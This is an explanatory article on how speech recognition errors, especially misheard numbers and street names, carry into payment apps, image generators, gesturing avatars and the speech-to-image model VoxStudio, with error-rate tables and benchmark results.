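# How speech recognition errors carry into the output of multimodal AI models

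## How speech reaches a generative model and how its errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. People use it for dictation, captions and court transcripts. It is also the first step in many generative AI systems, which use the text to produce an image, a medical note or an answer, or to make a payment. The speaker often never sees the text. If someone asks aloud for a picture of two dogs and the text reads "ten dogs", the image model may follow its instructions perfectly and still produce the wrong picture.

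### From sound to a ranked list of transcripts

A microphone delivers a waveform, a series of measurements of air pressure. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how a modern speech recogniser transcribes it. Every 10 milliseconds, the recogniser takes a window of about 25 milliseconds and measures its energy in each of 80 or 128 frequency bands, so one second of speech becomes a hundred columns of numbers. A neural network, the encoder, shortens this sequence and turns it into vectors that represent the speech sounds in context. Another network, the decoder, uses these vectors to generate the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

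At each step, the decoder assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h), where yᵢ is the next token, y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already produced, and h stands for the encoder's vectors. Multiplying the probabilities from all the steps gives the probability of a whole transcript. The best output would be the transcript with the highest probability, but there are far too many to try them all. A lecture from the University of Toronto (2026) describes the usual shortcut, beam search. The program keeps a few of the most probable partial transcripts, extends each by one token, keeps only the most probable few again, and repeats this until the end of the recording.

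The recognizer ends up with a ranked list of transcripts, called the hypothesis list or N-best list. If someone says "put two dogs on the grass", the list might have the correct sentence first, "put ten dogs on the grass" second, and a version without "the" third. An ordinary application passes on only the top transcript and discards the rest, along with the probabilities. The next component then receives the same text whether "two" was nearly certain or only slightly more probable than "ten".

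### Why fluent text wins

Because each probability depends on the words already written, the decoder contains a model of which words tend to follow which. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) explains that a recogniser acquires this internal language model even when it is trained only on recordings and their transcripts. Researchers can approximate the model by setting the acoustic part of the calculation to zero and seeing what the decoder still predicts.

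Developers often strengthen the effect on purpose by adding the score of a separate language model, trained only on text, at every step of the search. The search then maximises log P(recogniser) + λ log P(language model), where λ is a weight. Suppose the recogniser gives the words actually spoken 2.5 times the probability of a rival wording, while the language model gives the rival ten times the probability of the spoken words. At λ = 0.5, the factor of ten shrinks to its square root, about 3.2, which exceeds 2.5, so the search selects the rival. At λ = 0.3, the factor is only about 2, and the search selects the spoken words.

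This knowledge of language usually helps. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recognisers: one without a language model, three versions of OpenAI's Whisper, which learns its language model from transcripts, and five that use a ready-made large language model (LLM) as decoder. When noise was as loud as the speech, the word error rate rose only from 4.7% to 7.4% in the best LLM-based system and from 7.8% to 12.1% in the largest Whisper.

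The drawback is that some mistakes look like good English. When a speaker with an Indian accent said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", the largest Whisper model produced "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which a reader would have no reason to suspect. Rare words are especially vulnerable. According to *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026), recognisers may drop them or replace them with similar-sounding words that were more frequent in the training data.

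A recogniser that relies more on a language model does not necessarily invent more text. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out stretches of the audio, Whisper fell into long repetitive loops, while the LLM decoders inserted 38 times fewer words. The design of the audio encoder seemed to matter more than the size of the language model. In *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens at each step that were at least 55% as probable as the most probable one. In their runs with the recogniser Qwen3-ASR, the average was 1.08 per step, including the most probable token itself, so at most steps the decoder had no serious alternative, right or wrong.

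### With a transcript in between, or without one

The simplest way to use a transcript is to pass it to another model, in a pipeline called a cascade. Its parts can come from different makers, and engineers can improve each one separately. However, only text passes from one part to the next, so the language model never receives the speaker's emotion, intonation or speaking rate, as *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on voice dialogue, points out. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, give the example of sarcasm, where a listener may recognize from the tone of voice that the words mean their opposite. They also note that errors compound along the chain and that each model adds delay.

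A speech language model takes in speech without first transcribing it. An encoder much like a recogniser's turns the sound into vectors, and a network called an adapter converts these into the form in which the language model represents text. The language model then processes the sound vectors and the vectors for any typed instructions as one sequence, and generates its answer token by token. The system does not have to choose between "two" and "ten" before it starts to answer, and tone of voice can in principle reach the language model. Some detail may still be lost, because the encoder and adapter usually shorten the sequence. Experiments are needed to show whether these models do better in practice.

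*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines what a cascade loses as the information the audio carries about the right output minus the information the transcript carries about it. This difference is close to zero for a factual question in clear speech, but not for detecting sarcasm. A transcription error widens the gap even for the simplest question, because the transcript then lacks a word that was spoken.

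A system's components alone do not show which kind it is. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) studies a system that combines a speech encoder, a connector and an LLM but only transcribes speech. If another model takes its transcript as input, the two form a cascade.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with a correct text, the reference, using the fewest possible edits. It counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

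WER = (S + D + I) / N

The request "put two dogs on the grass" has six words. The transcript "put ten dogs on the grass" contains one substitution, so its WER is 1/6, or 16.7%. The transcript "put two dogs on grass" contains one deletion, so its WER is also 1/6. An image model will very probably draw what the speaker wanted from the second transcript, but it should draw eight extra dogs from the first. WER gives every word the same weight, so omitting an article counts as much as getting a number wrong.

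Inserted words count as errors too, so WER can exceed 100%. It also varies greatly with the kind of speech. Jurafsky and Martin list rough figures for good systems around 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on cleanly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on meetings, and 25.5% on dinner parties with distant microphones. A single advertised error rate is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a system will transcribe a command spoken in a kitchen.

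### Kinds of error

In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) classified errors by type. They ran 20 recognisers on recordings that ranged from audiobooks to air traffic control, and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, compare each transcript with its reference. The model's instructions listed five classes: phonetic error, language error, oscillation, hallucination and no error. The table shows these classes beside the everyday names for the errors. The classes given for the deletion and the insertion follow from the wording of the instructions.

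| Kind of error | Spoken | Transcript | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike substitution | "A millimeter roughly equals…" | "Miller made her roughly…" | Phonetic error |
| Deletion | "put two dogs on the grass" | "put two dogs on grass" | No error, since the meaning survives; otherwise language error |
| Insertion | "in korea carnations express…" | "in korea the carnations express…" | No error, or language error |
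| Repetition | "I will go to New York City!" | "Ay ay ay ay ay…" | Oscillation |
| Fabricated text | "ripped ocean jumper" | "Thank you." | Hallucination |

WER can differ widely between datasets while the share of transcripts classed as hallucinations barely changes. On legal recordings, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 18.8%, and 15.4% of its transcripts counted as hallucinations. On air traffic control recordings, its WER was more than three times as high, at 65.3%, but only 17.6% of its transcripts counted as hallucinations. This is partly because trivial formatting differences, such as writing "23" where the reference had "two three", greatly increased WER.

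These shares are approximate. On 500 badly wrong transcripts, two human judges agreed 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a human 60% of the time. The definitions also overlap. "Ten" for "two" could count as a phonetic error, but it could also count as a hallucination, because that class includes "meaningful contradictions" and one of its examples is a transcript that changes a patient's paracetamol to amoxicillin. It is clearer to reserve "fabricated text" for words that correspond to nothing in the audio, and to treat "ten" for "two" as a substitution that matters.

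Losing track of the audio also seems not to be enough to make a recogniser fabricate text. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) intervened in the late stage of processing that two recognisers relied on to follow the audio. The output became garbled or repetitive, but none of the 354 judged cases was a fluent invention. The fluency must therefore come from something else, presumably the decoder's knowledge of language.

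### Eleven dictation systems in late 2026

In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors are distributed in systems now on the market. In October and early November 2026, they streamed 106 English messages to eleven recognisers, two of which they ran themselves. One team member read all the messages, 73 in a quiet room, 17 with a fan running and 16 in a whisper. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, but they have released the English recordings and every transcript for others to check.

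The two WER columns below are percentages of the words in the script. The last three columns are percentages of each system's wrong words, over all 106 messages.

| System | WER, quiet | WER, whispered | Number format | Names | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 6.9 | 5.0 | 24 | 5 | 22 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 7.3 | 8.8 | 35 | 5 | 14 |
| Zoom Scribe | 7.4 | 34.7 | 18 | 4 | 21 |
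| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 8.2 | 30.5 | 27 | 3 | 23 |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 8.2 | 8.9 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Whisper Large V3, self-hosted | 8.3 | 10.1 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 9.0 | 30.9 | 26 | 4 | 19 |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 9.5 | 11.3 | 30 | 4 | 19 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 12.8 | 9.1 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 15 | 4 | 18 |
| Qwen3-ASR, self-hosted | 13.6 | 46.6 | 31 | 4 | 14 |

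Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe perform about equally in a quiet room. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's system left out 28% of the words and GPT-Live-Transcribe about 1%. Those figures come from only sixteen messages read by one person, but the difference held on recordings of 107 other people whispering, where Zoom's system left out 23% of the words and GPT-Live-Transcribe left out 0.4%.

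Some of the losses happened before the audio reached a recogniser. Many applications run a voice activity detector, a program that decides which parts of a recording contain speech. When Mansoor and colleagues used one to remove apparent silence before running Whisper, the WER on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Qwen3-ASR's poor figure has a similar cause. When the team relaxed the speech detection in their own set-up, the share of whispered words that Qwen3-ASR missed fell from 32% to 6%.

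WER also depends on the reference transcript. The reader sometimes repeated a word or corrected a slip, and a system that transcribed this accurately was marked wrong when scored against the script. When the reference is what the reader actually said, Gemini's WER in the quiet room falls from 6.9% to 3.7%.

The column for numbers covers those the system recognized correctly but wrote in the other form, such as "seven" for "7" or the reverse. WER counts each of these as an error, and they make up between 14% and 35% of wrong words. This share therefore does not measure how often a system gets a dictated dose or price wrong. GPT-Live-Transcribe, which has the highest share, wrote 45% of the script's digits as words.

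The researchers don't count misheard numbers separately. Their near-miss class covers wrong words of four letters or more that differ from the right one by one or two letters, such as "request" for "requests". "Ten" for "two" is too short to qualify, and "fifteen" is three edits away from "fifty", so both would count as ordinary wrong words, which make up 46% to 63% of the total. Subtraction gives a rough estimate of how often numbers were misheard. The script contained 276 numbers in digits, and the researchers report how many of these each system kept as digits or wrote out as words. The remainder, which the system misheard or missed, ranges from about 2% for Gemini to 16% for Deepgram and 19% for Qwen3-ASR. Much of Qwen3-ASR's figure probably comes from the whispered words it dropped.

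Names make up a small share of the wrong words mainly because they account for only 183 of the 10,776 words. Deepgram's system, without its custom-vocabulary option, transcribed 81% of them correctly, compared with 91% of other words. That gap adds about 0.2 percentage points to its WER. If a recogniser got every name in the script wrong, those errors would account for only 1.7 points of its WER.

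## Misheard numbers in payments, pictures and gestures

Errors in names and numbers barely change a recogniser's word error rate (WER), but some applications depend almost entirely on those words. A payment app needs an amount and a recipient, and a taxi dispatcher needs a street.

Number words are hard for recognisers because the rest of the sentence does so little to narrow down which number was said. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes a recogniser as looking for the most probable words that fit the sounds. For most words, this settles any doubt. If the audio fits both "two dogs on the grass" and "two docks on the grass", "dogs" is far more probable. But "send Maria fifteen dollars" and "send Maria fifty dollars" are both ordinary sentences, so the recogniser has to choose almost entirely by sound. The two numbers differ in little more than a final "n" and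 the stress, and the stress is unreliable because English speakers often stress the first syllable of "fifteen" when a noun follows.

"Two" and "to" can sound exactly alike, as can "four" and "for", so the recogniser has to rely on the neighbouring words to tell them apart. These are usually enough, but "move two files" and "move to Files" are both plausible computer commands.

The model that receives the transcript has even less information for detecting a misheard number. "Put ten dogs on the grass" is a valid request whether or not the speaker said "ten", and grammar reveals an error only in special cases such as "one dogs". A correct number can also mislead if its unit changes, for example if "two flights of stairs" becomes "two steps". To detect such mistakes, a system would need a second source, such as the recording or a picture of the scene.

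### An amount to be paid

In *SpeakPay*, Subedi (2026) measured how such errors affect payments. SpeakPay is a voice-operated digital wallet for visually impaired people in Nepal, where the common payment apps rely on icons and on-screen forms. Students and staff at an engineering college recorded 403 commands in Nepali, such as sending a sum to a named person or loading money into the wallet. Subedi used 303 of them to adapt Whisper large-v2 and kept 60 for the final test. The adaptation method, LoRA, leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, here fewer than 0.6% of the total.

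A simple rule-based program then extracted the command type, amount and recipient from each transcript. A transaction counted as successful if all three matched what the program extracted from the correct transcript.

| Result on the 60 test commands (%) | Original Whisper | Adapted Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 129.95 | 42.58 |
| Numerals correct | 0.0 | 73.9 |
| Type of command correct | 73.33 | 98.33 |
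| Amount correct | 12.28 | 54.39 |
| Recipient correct | 5.26 | 42.11 |
| Whole transaction correct | 1.67 | 33.33 |

The original model matched some amounts without getting any numerals right, presumably because some commands contained no amount. Adaptation helped a lot, but two-thirds of commands still failed, nearly always because of the amount or the recipient.

In 25 of the 60 commands, the adapted model got exactly one number wrong. Most often it added or dropped zeros, turning 5,000 into 50,000 or 650,000 into 65,000. Subedi suspects confusion over the words *hajaar* (thousand) and *laakh* (hundred thousand). A simpler explanation for the first example may be that the model misheard *paanch* (five) as *pachaas* (fifty), much as "fifteen" can be misheard as "fifty" in English.

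In other commands the model put a 5 in front of the amount, so that 800 became 5,800. Subedi attributes this to a resemblance between *paanch* (five) and *rupaiya* (rupees), which also often occur together in the training data. The words do not sound much alike, so the frequent pairing seems the more likely cause. Subedi's third pattern is confusion between similar-sounding numbers, such as 1 and 12. However, the example given, 20,000 transcribed as 120,000, could also be an extra leading digit.

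A payment can also fail when the model recognizes the number correctly. Subedi tested a smaller Whisper model that another developer had trained on general Nepali speech, and it too scored 0% on numerals. It wrote them as words, the equivalent of "three thousand one hundred twenty-five", but the wallet's payment program could only read digits, so the mismatch stops the payment. Mansoor and colleagues found the same mismatch in dictation systems. In an email, it is only a matter of style.

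Simulated telephone sound raised the adapted model's WER only from 42.6% to 46.7%. Street noise raised it to 54.4% at an SNR of 10 dB, and to 103.9% when the noise was as loud as the speech. Subedi does not report numeral accuracy for these conditions, and WER is a poor substitute for it. When Subedi increased the training set from 200 to 300 recordings, WER rose from 49.5% to 54.1%, but the share of successful transactions also rose, from 35.0% to 38.3%. That gain is only two commands, so it may be chance.

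The results may overstate the system's accuracy, because the same people may have recorded both the training and test commands. A wrong transcript does not immediately move money, because the app first speaks the command back and asks for confirmation. Subedi considers this step necessary at these error rates.

### Street names

SpeakPay got the recipient wrong even more often than the amount. As with numbers, the rest of the sentence rarely indicates which name to expect. For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. They ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 recognisers from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft, and accepted any spelling that sounded right, such as "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez".

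On average, the recognisers got 44% of the names wrong. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a post about the same models and recordings, gives 39%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The largest Whisper model got 27% of the names wrong, compared with an overall WER of 14%.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the errors occurred because the names were unfamiliar to the recognisers. They used the models that accept written instructions, Whisper and Microsoft's Phi-4. Adding an instruction to expect an address made almost no difference. They then supplied all 29 names, a far shorter list than a real dispatcher would need to cover a whole city's streets. Average accuracy reached only 76%, so about a quarter of the time the models still produced the wrong name from the list or something not on it. Unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore only part of the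 problem, and the models also have trouble telling similar sounds apart.

Across the 15 recognisers, accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people whose primary language was not English. Zhou and colleagues reduced the gap by training Whisper on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings, in which a voice generator pronounced the street names as if they were words in Spanish, Russian or another language. Most of the benefit came from training on the same names that were in the test. When they trained a model on other street names, accuracy on the San Francisco names rose only from about 40% to 46%.

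A misheard name can be easier to catch than a misheard amount, because the name may not exist, while 800 misheard as 5,800 is still a valid sum. Zhou and colleagues looked up the transcripts of a small Whisper model in Google Maps, which can still find the right place when the recogniser writes "Alemony" for "Alemany". It found no location for 9% of the recordings, and in those cases a dispatcher could ask again. Errors that lead to a real but wrong place are more dangerous. Excluding the failed searches and a few very distant results, the destination was off by an average of 1.26 miles for people whose only primary language was English and 2.4 miles for those with a different primary language.

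### Several numbers in one request

Many requests contain more than one number, and a single error can spoil the whole. Suppose a recogniser gets each number wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets one number right with probability 1 − *p* and all *k* numbers right with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

When *p* is small, this is roughly *k* times *p*. The table applies the formula to three error rates. In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, Gemini's recogniser misheard or missed roughly 2% of the numbers and Deepgram's roughly 16%. The adapted model in SpeakPay got 26.1% of numerals wrong.

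| Numbers in the request | *p* = 2% | *p* = 16% | *p* = 26.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 29.4% | 45.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 58.2% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.5% | 95.1% |

Even the best of these systems would garble about one in five requests with ten numbers, such as a long shopping list or a set of measurements.

Real errors tend to cluster, though, because a noisy room or an unfamiliar accent affects every number in a request. Suppose a recogniser makes no mistakes with nine speakers out of ten but gets 20% of the tenth speaker's numbers wrong. The average error rate is still 2%, but only 8.9% of requests with ten numbers would contain an error, rather than the 18.3% expected if errors were independent. In this case the formula overstates how many requests go wrong overall, while the tenth speaker faces an error in 89% of such requests.

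Errors in the SpeakPay results seem to cluster in the same commands. If errors in the type of command, the amount and the recipient were independent, about 22.5% of transactions would be fully correct (0.983 × 0.544 × 0.421). Subedi measured 33.3%, so some commands were evidently easier than others on all three counts.

### The number of objects in a picture

When a transcript containing a wrong number goes to an image generator, the picture should show the wrong number of objects. How closely the picture matches the transcript depends on whether the generator can count, and in 2024 most could not count reliably. In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024) introduced the GeckoNum benchmark and tested 12 generators on prompts such as "7 kangaroos", with numbers mostly between one and ten. Five people counted the objects in each picture without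 seeing the prompt. The best generator, DALL·E 3, produced the exact number 45.2% of the time, compared with 20.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Accuracy fell quickly as the number grew.

Newer generators still have trouble with larger numbers. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked Qwen-Image for between 12 and 30 objects, people found the exact number in 21% of the pictures. Prompts that asked for more objects tended to produce more, but not consistently. People found the requested number in 37% of the pictures where the objects formed complete rows and columns, and in 13% of the rest.

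*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 100 objects and included five commercial services: OpenAI's image generation, Gemini, Sora, Midjourney and Grok. Its score measures how close the count is to the request, and is essentially 1 − |objects counted − objects requested| / objects requested, so 15 objects instead of 20 would score 0.75. No commercial service reached 0.75 on requests for up to 25 objects of one kind, and none scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100. The OpenAI pictures came from DALL·E 3 in early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the company's current generator. Scores above 50 objects are also less certain, because people disagree about the count in that range.

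Wadhwa and colleagues offer a partial explanation for missing objects. Suppose a picture has room for *M* separate objects and the generator places *n* objects at random, without checking which places are free. Objects that land in the same place merge. The expected number of visible objects is then

*M*[1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ]

In a picture with room for 100 objects, a request for 15 would yield about 14 visible objects and a request for 50 would yield between 39 and 40, because collisions become more common as the picture fills up. A grid avoids collisions, and NumBench prompts that asked for one scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.32 for prompts that asked for a random arrangement. This difference does not prove that collisions cause the shortage, and the collision model cannot explain pictures with too many objects.

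These figures also depend on whether a person or a model counts the objects. On Qwen-Image's pictures, the object detector SAM 3 matched human counts exactly only 55% of the time and found 2.5 objects too few on average. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), the language model Gemma3n scored a set of generated pictures four to six percentage points higher than people did. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *MMMG* that GPT-4o counted accurately up to about ten objects but was often wrong beyond that. Human counts are therefore more reliable for large numbers, at least up to about 50.

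For a request of around 20 objects, the generator makes errors much more often than the recogniser. Qwen-Image missed the exact number in 79% of the pictures in that range, while the recognisers tested by Mansoor and colleagues lost between 2% and 19% of numbers. But the recogniser's errors can be much larger. Few people will notice if the generator draws 17 dogs instead of 15. If the recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the generator will probably miss 50 as well, and the speaker will still get far too many dogs. Because the generator's count is inexact, someone who receives 39 dogs also cannot tell from the picture whether the transcript contained "thirty", "forty" or "fifty".

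### Fingers held up by an avatar

Some systems animate a virtual character so that it gestures while it talks. Most gestures just follow the rhythm of speech, but a few carry meaning, such as holding up two fingers. These are rare in recordings of people talking, so a network trained on such recordings seldom learns them. *Semantic Gesticulator* (Zhang, Ao and colleagues, 2024) solved this by looking the gestures up in a library of more than 200 types, which two performers recorded with motion-capture equipment.

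The system uses the sound and the transcript for different purposes. One network takes features of the sound, such as its rhythm, and generates continuous movement to match. A language model takes the transcript and copies it out, inserting the name of a gesture wherever one seems to fit. In one example from the paper, it adds the label FINGERS 'FIVE' after "five" in "Now five years later". The system finds that gesture in the library, looks up when the word occurs in the recording, and moves the gesture to the nearest beat in the speech. It then blends a one-second clip of the gesture into the movement. In another example, the character makes a V-sign at the word "two".

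A transcription error would carry through this process to the gesture. If a speaker said "nine years later" and the recogniser wrote "five", the language model would probably select the five-finger gesture, and the avatar would hold up five fingers while the audience heard "nine". If the recogniser wrote "two" for "to", the avatar might make a V-sign when the speaker had not mentioned a number. The network that receives the sound could not prevent this, because it controls only the rhythmic movement and not the language model's choice of gesture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the lookup ignores the sound, but their concern is that it may place gestures where the voice has no emphasis.

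There appears to be no published case of a misheard number producing a wrong gesture, so these examples are inferred from how the system works. But the conditions for such an error exist. Zhang and colleagues used a speech recogniser to produce the transcripts for one of their two main datasets, and speakers tend to gesture on number words. In *Understanding Co-speech Gestures in-the-wild* (2025), "one", "two" and "first" were among the words on which a model most often detected gestures in videos of people talking.

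*SiGnature* (Rosenthal, Koren and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, follows the same plan. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording and timestamps each word, and GPT-4 then attaches gestures to the transcript. For "The police shot", GPT-4 adds a shooting gesture at "shot". A person then filters the suggestions and could catch a misheard number, but only by comparing the transcript with the recording.

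Rosenthal and colleagues also tested what happens when the text is wrong. Their movement generator uses the sound, the individual words and a summary of the whole sentence. With the correct sentence, the generated movement had a distance of 4.72 from real human movement. Leaving the sentence out raised the distance to 5.37, and replacing it with the unrelated sentence "I am tired" raised it to 10.88. A single misheard number would change the summary much less than an unrelated sentence would, so it would probably have little effect on the overall movement, even if the finger sign was wrong.

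*RoboGesture* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) controls a humanoid robot's gestures directly from sound, without a transcript. During training, part of the system learns to name the appropriate gesture from about 300 possibilities. On new recordings, it named the exact gesture 64.7% of the time, or 72.8% if interchangeable gestures, such as different greetings, count as correct. The robot's final movement does not depend on this choice alone, so these figures don't measure how often the robot gestures correctly, but they do show that errors are still common when a system works directly from sound.

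Looking up gestures from a transcript also produces many poor choices unrelated to mishearing. When Wang and colleagues ran Semantic Gesticulator on 100 test videos, it produced 94 recognisable meaningful gestures, but only 42.6% of them suited the context. A viewer who sees an avatar hold up the wrong number of fingers would therefore have little reason to suspect the speech recogniser in particular.

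## Images generated from spoken descriptions

When a speech recognizer mishears a noun or a number, the generated picture shows the wrong objects or the wrong number of them. The simplest speech-to-image systems have no protection against this. *Generative AI Model For Semantic Image Construction From Audio Prompts* (Mithuna, Umesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. A small version of Whisper transcribes the description, a program polishes the transcript, and Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, produces a picture from the result. If the transcript is short or unclear, the program adds stock phrases such as "cinematic lighting", which could make the picture more attractive without correcting the misheard words. Mithuna and colleagues list misheard noisy speech among the system's limitations, but they don't measure how often it spoils a picture.

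Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What You Say*, introduced VoxStudio, which generates pictures directly from speech, without a transcript. They argue that transcription errors carry over into the picture and that text loses the speaker's tone of voice. They also point out that many languages have no written form, so a cascade cannot serve their speakers. Their experiments included a cascade, so readers can check the argument about errors.

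### How VoxStudio turns speech into a picture

Like a speech recogniser, VoxStudio begins with a speech encoder. Lee and colleagues tried Whisper's encoder and another called SONAR, which is trained to give similar vectors to speech and text with the same meaning. SONAR worked better. Its last layer normally merges the sequence of vectors into one, so the team removed that layer to preserve more of the wording and tone.

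The sequence is too long for an image generator to use efficiently. Whisper's encoder produces up to 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of speech, whereas the text encoder in Stable Diffusion accepts at most 77 tokens. VoxStudio therefore shortens the sequence by a factor of eight. Lee and colleagues show in a shorter version of the paper that this happens in three steps. At each step, a Transformer block combines information from across the sequence, and a convolution then halves its length by merging neighbouring vectors. At Whisper's rate, a four-second caption of about ten words would start as 200 vectors and end as 25.

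These vectors then guide the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. At every step, cross-attention layers calculate how relevant each speech vector is to each region of the unfinished picture. The average of the vectors, weighted by relevance, influences what appears in that region. Stable Diffusion ordinarily uses vectors from written text, which VoxStudio replaces with the speech vectors.

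During training, the network predicts the noise that was added to a photograph, given the noisy photograph and its spoken caption. The error in this prediction is the only training signal. Because training doesn't check individual words, the system can learn to tell "bagel" from "beagle" only from the pictures that accompany them.

VoxStudio was trained on 591,000 recordings from SpokenCOCO, in which people read captions of everyday photographs aloud, and 208,000 from VoxEmoset. Lee and colleagues created VoxEmoset from photographs that evoke enjoyment, anger, disgust, fear or sadness. A multimodal language model wrote a neutral caption for each photograph, and a voice generator spoke the caption with the matching emotion.

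### Original text, transcripts and direct speech

Lee and colleagues compared the systems on two standard measures. CLIPScore (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) measures how well a picture matches a text, using the cosine similarity between the vectors that a network called CLIP computes for the two. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017), measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real ones, so a lower FID is better.

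Hessel and colleagues multiply the cosine by 2.5, but the CLIPScores in the table appear to be the cosine times 100. Emotion accuracy is the percentage of pictures in which an image classifier detected the intended emotion. The last two rows show versions in which the team also retrained the image generator on both datasets.

| Input to the image generator | FID, SpokenCOCO | CLIPScore, SpokenCOCO | CLIPScore, VoxEmoset | Emotion accuracy, VoxEmoset (%) |
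|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 23.37 | 31.14 | 31.70 | 60.81 |
| Whisper transcript | 22.95 | 31.08 | 31.57 | 60.41 |
| Speech (VoxStudio) | 27.20 | 28.71 | 28.71 | 67.09 |
| Original caption, generator retrained | 22.45 | 31.77 | 31.72 | 69.38 |
| Speech (VoxStudio), generator retrained | 27.15 | 27.27 | 29.04 | 71.70 |

On SpokenCOCO, replacing the original captions with Whisper's transcripts lowered CLIPScore by 0.06, while generating images directly from the speech lowered it by 2.43. FID was slightly better with the transcripts than with the original captions, presumably by chance. On these averages, transcription errors are a weak reason to avoid transcribing speech before generating images.

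Part of the direct model's deficit may come from the measure. Stable Diffusion 1.5 processes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so a score based on CLIP may be biased towards pictures generated from text. The scale is also hard to interpret, because the real photographs in SpokenCOCO score 30.42 against their own captions, lower than the pictures Stable Diffusion generated from those captions.

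The gap between text and speech also varies with the model, and clean speech doesn't always produce a picture that matches the caption less well. *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) describes a single model that accepts text, speech and images. The model received 10,000 captions, each once as text and once as clean synthetic speech. With 256 generation steps, the average similarity between caption and picture was 0.235 for text and 0.225 for speech. With 10 steps, speech scored higher, at 0.231 compared with 0.226 for text.

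VoxStudio does better on emotion. It reached 67.1% without any change to the image generator, compared with 60.8% for ordinary Stable Diffusion given the original text. However, VoxStudio had trained on a dataset of emotional pictures that ordinary Stable Diffusion had not. When Lee and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion on the same pictures with written captions, it reached 69.4% without any voice input. The captions contained no emotional language, but their subjects probably indicated the emotion, since some scenes are frightening or disgusting however neutrally one describes them. The retrained VoxStudio reached 71.7%, so about 2.3 points of its lead can be attributed to the voice. With 10,000 prompts, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

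In a test with 25 images, 26 participants chose VoxStudio's picture 57% of the time when asked which better matched the emotion in the speech.

Using tone of voice also creates a new way to get an unwanted picture. Given a description of a sliced tomato on a white plate, spoken with disgust, VoxStudio generated a distorted tomato. Lee and colleagues count this as a success because the disgust was intended. But a speaker who sounds tired or annoyed for an unrelated reason might also get a gloomier picture than they wanted, even if the system recognized every word. The emotional training also made images match their descriptions less closely. A version trained only on SpokenCOCO had a CLIPScore of 29.04 on that dataset, and adding the emotional recordings lowered it to 27.27.

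### How an average conceals a wrong picture

The difference of 0.06 between captions and transcripts is an average over 10,000 prompts. If a share *f* of the pictures lose *d* points each and the rest stay the same, the average falls by

*f* × *d*

If 60 of the 10,000 pictures each lost ten points, the average score would drop by exactly 0.06. The 60 speakers might get pictures of things they never mentioned, yet the published score would barely change. The same drop could come from 600 pictures losing one point each, and the average doesn't show which happened. Pictures that happen to turn out better from a transcript would raise the average and hide even more failures.

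Chance is also a problem, because an image generator produces a different picture each time it starts from different noise. If the scores of individual pictures had a standard deviation of three points, the average scores of two sets of 10,000 pictures would typically differ by about 0.04 points even with identical prompts. The comparison therefore cannot show whether Whisper's errors had any effect.

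CLIPScore also makes mistakes on single pictures. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 photographs, each with a correct caption and a copy of that caption in which one noun phrase was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Misheard nouns create the same kind of mismatch between text and picture. The correct caption got the higher score 87.2% of the time.

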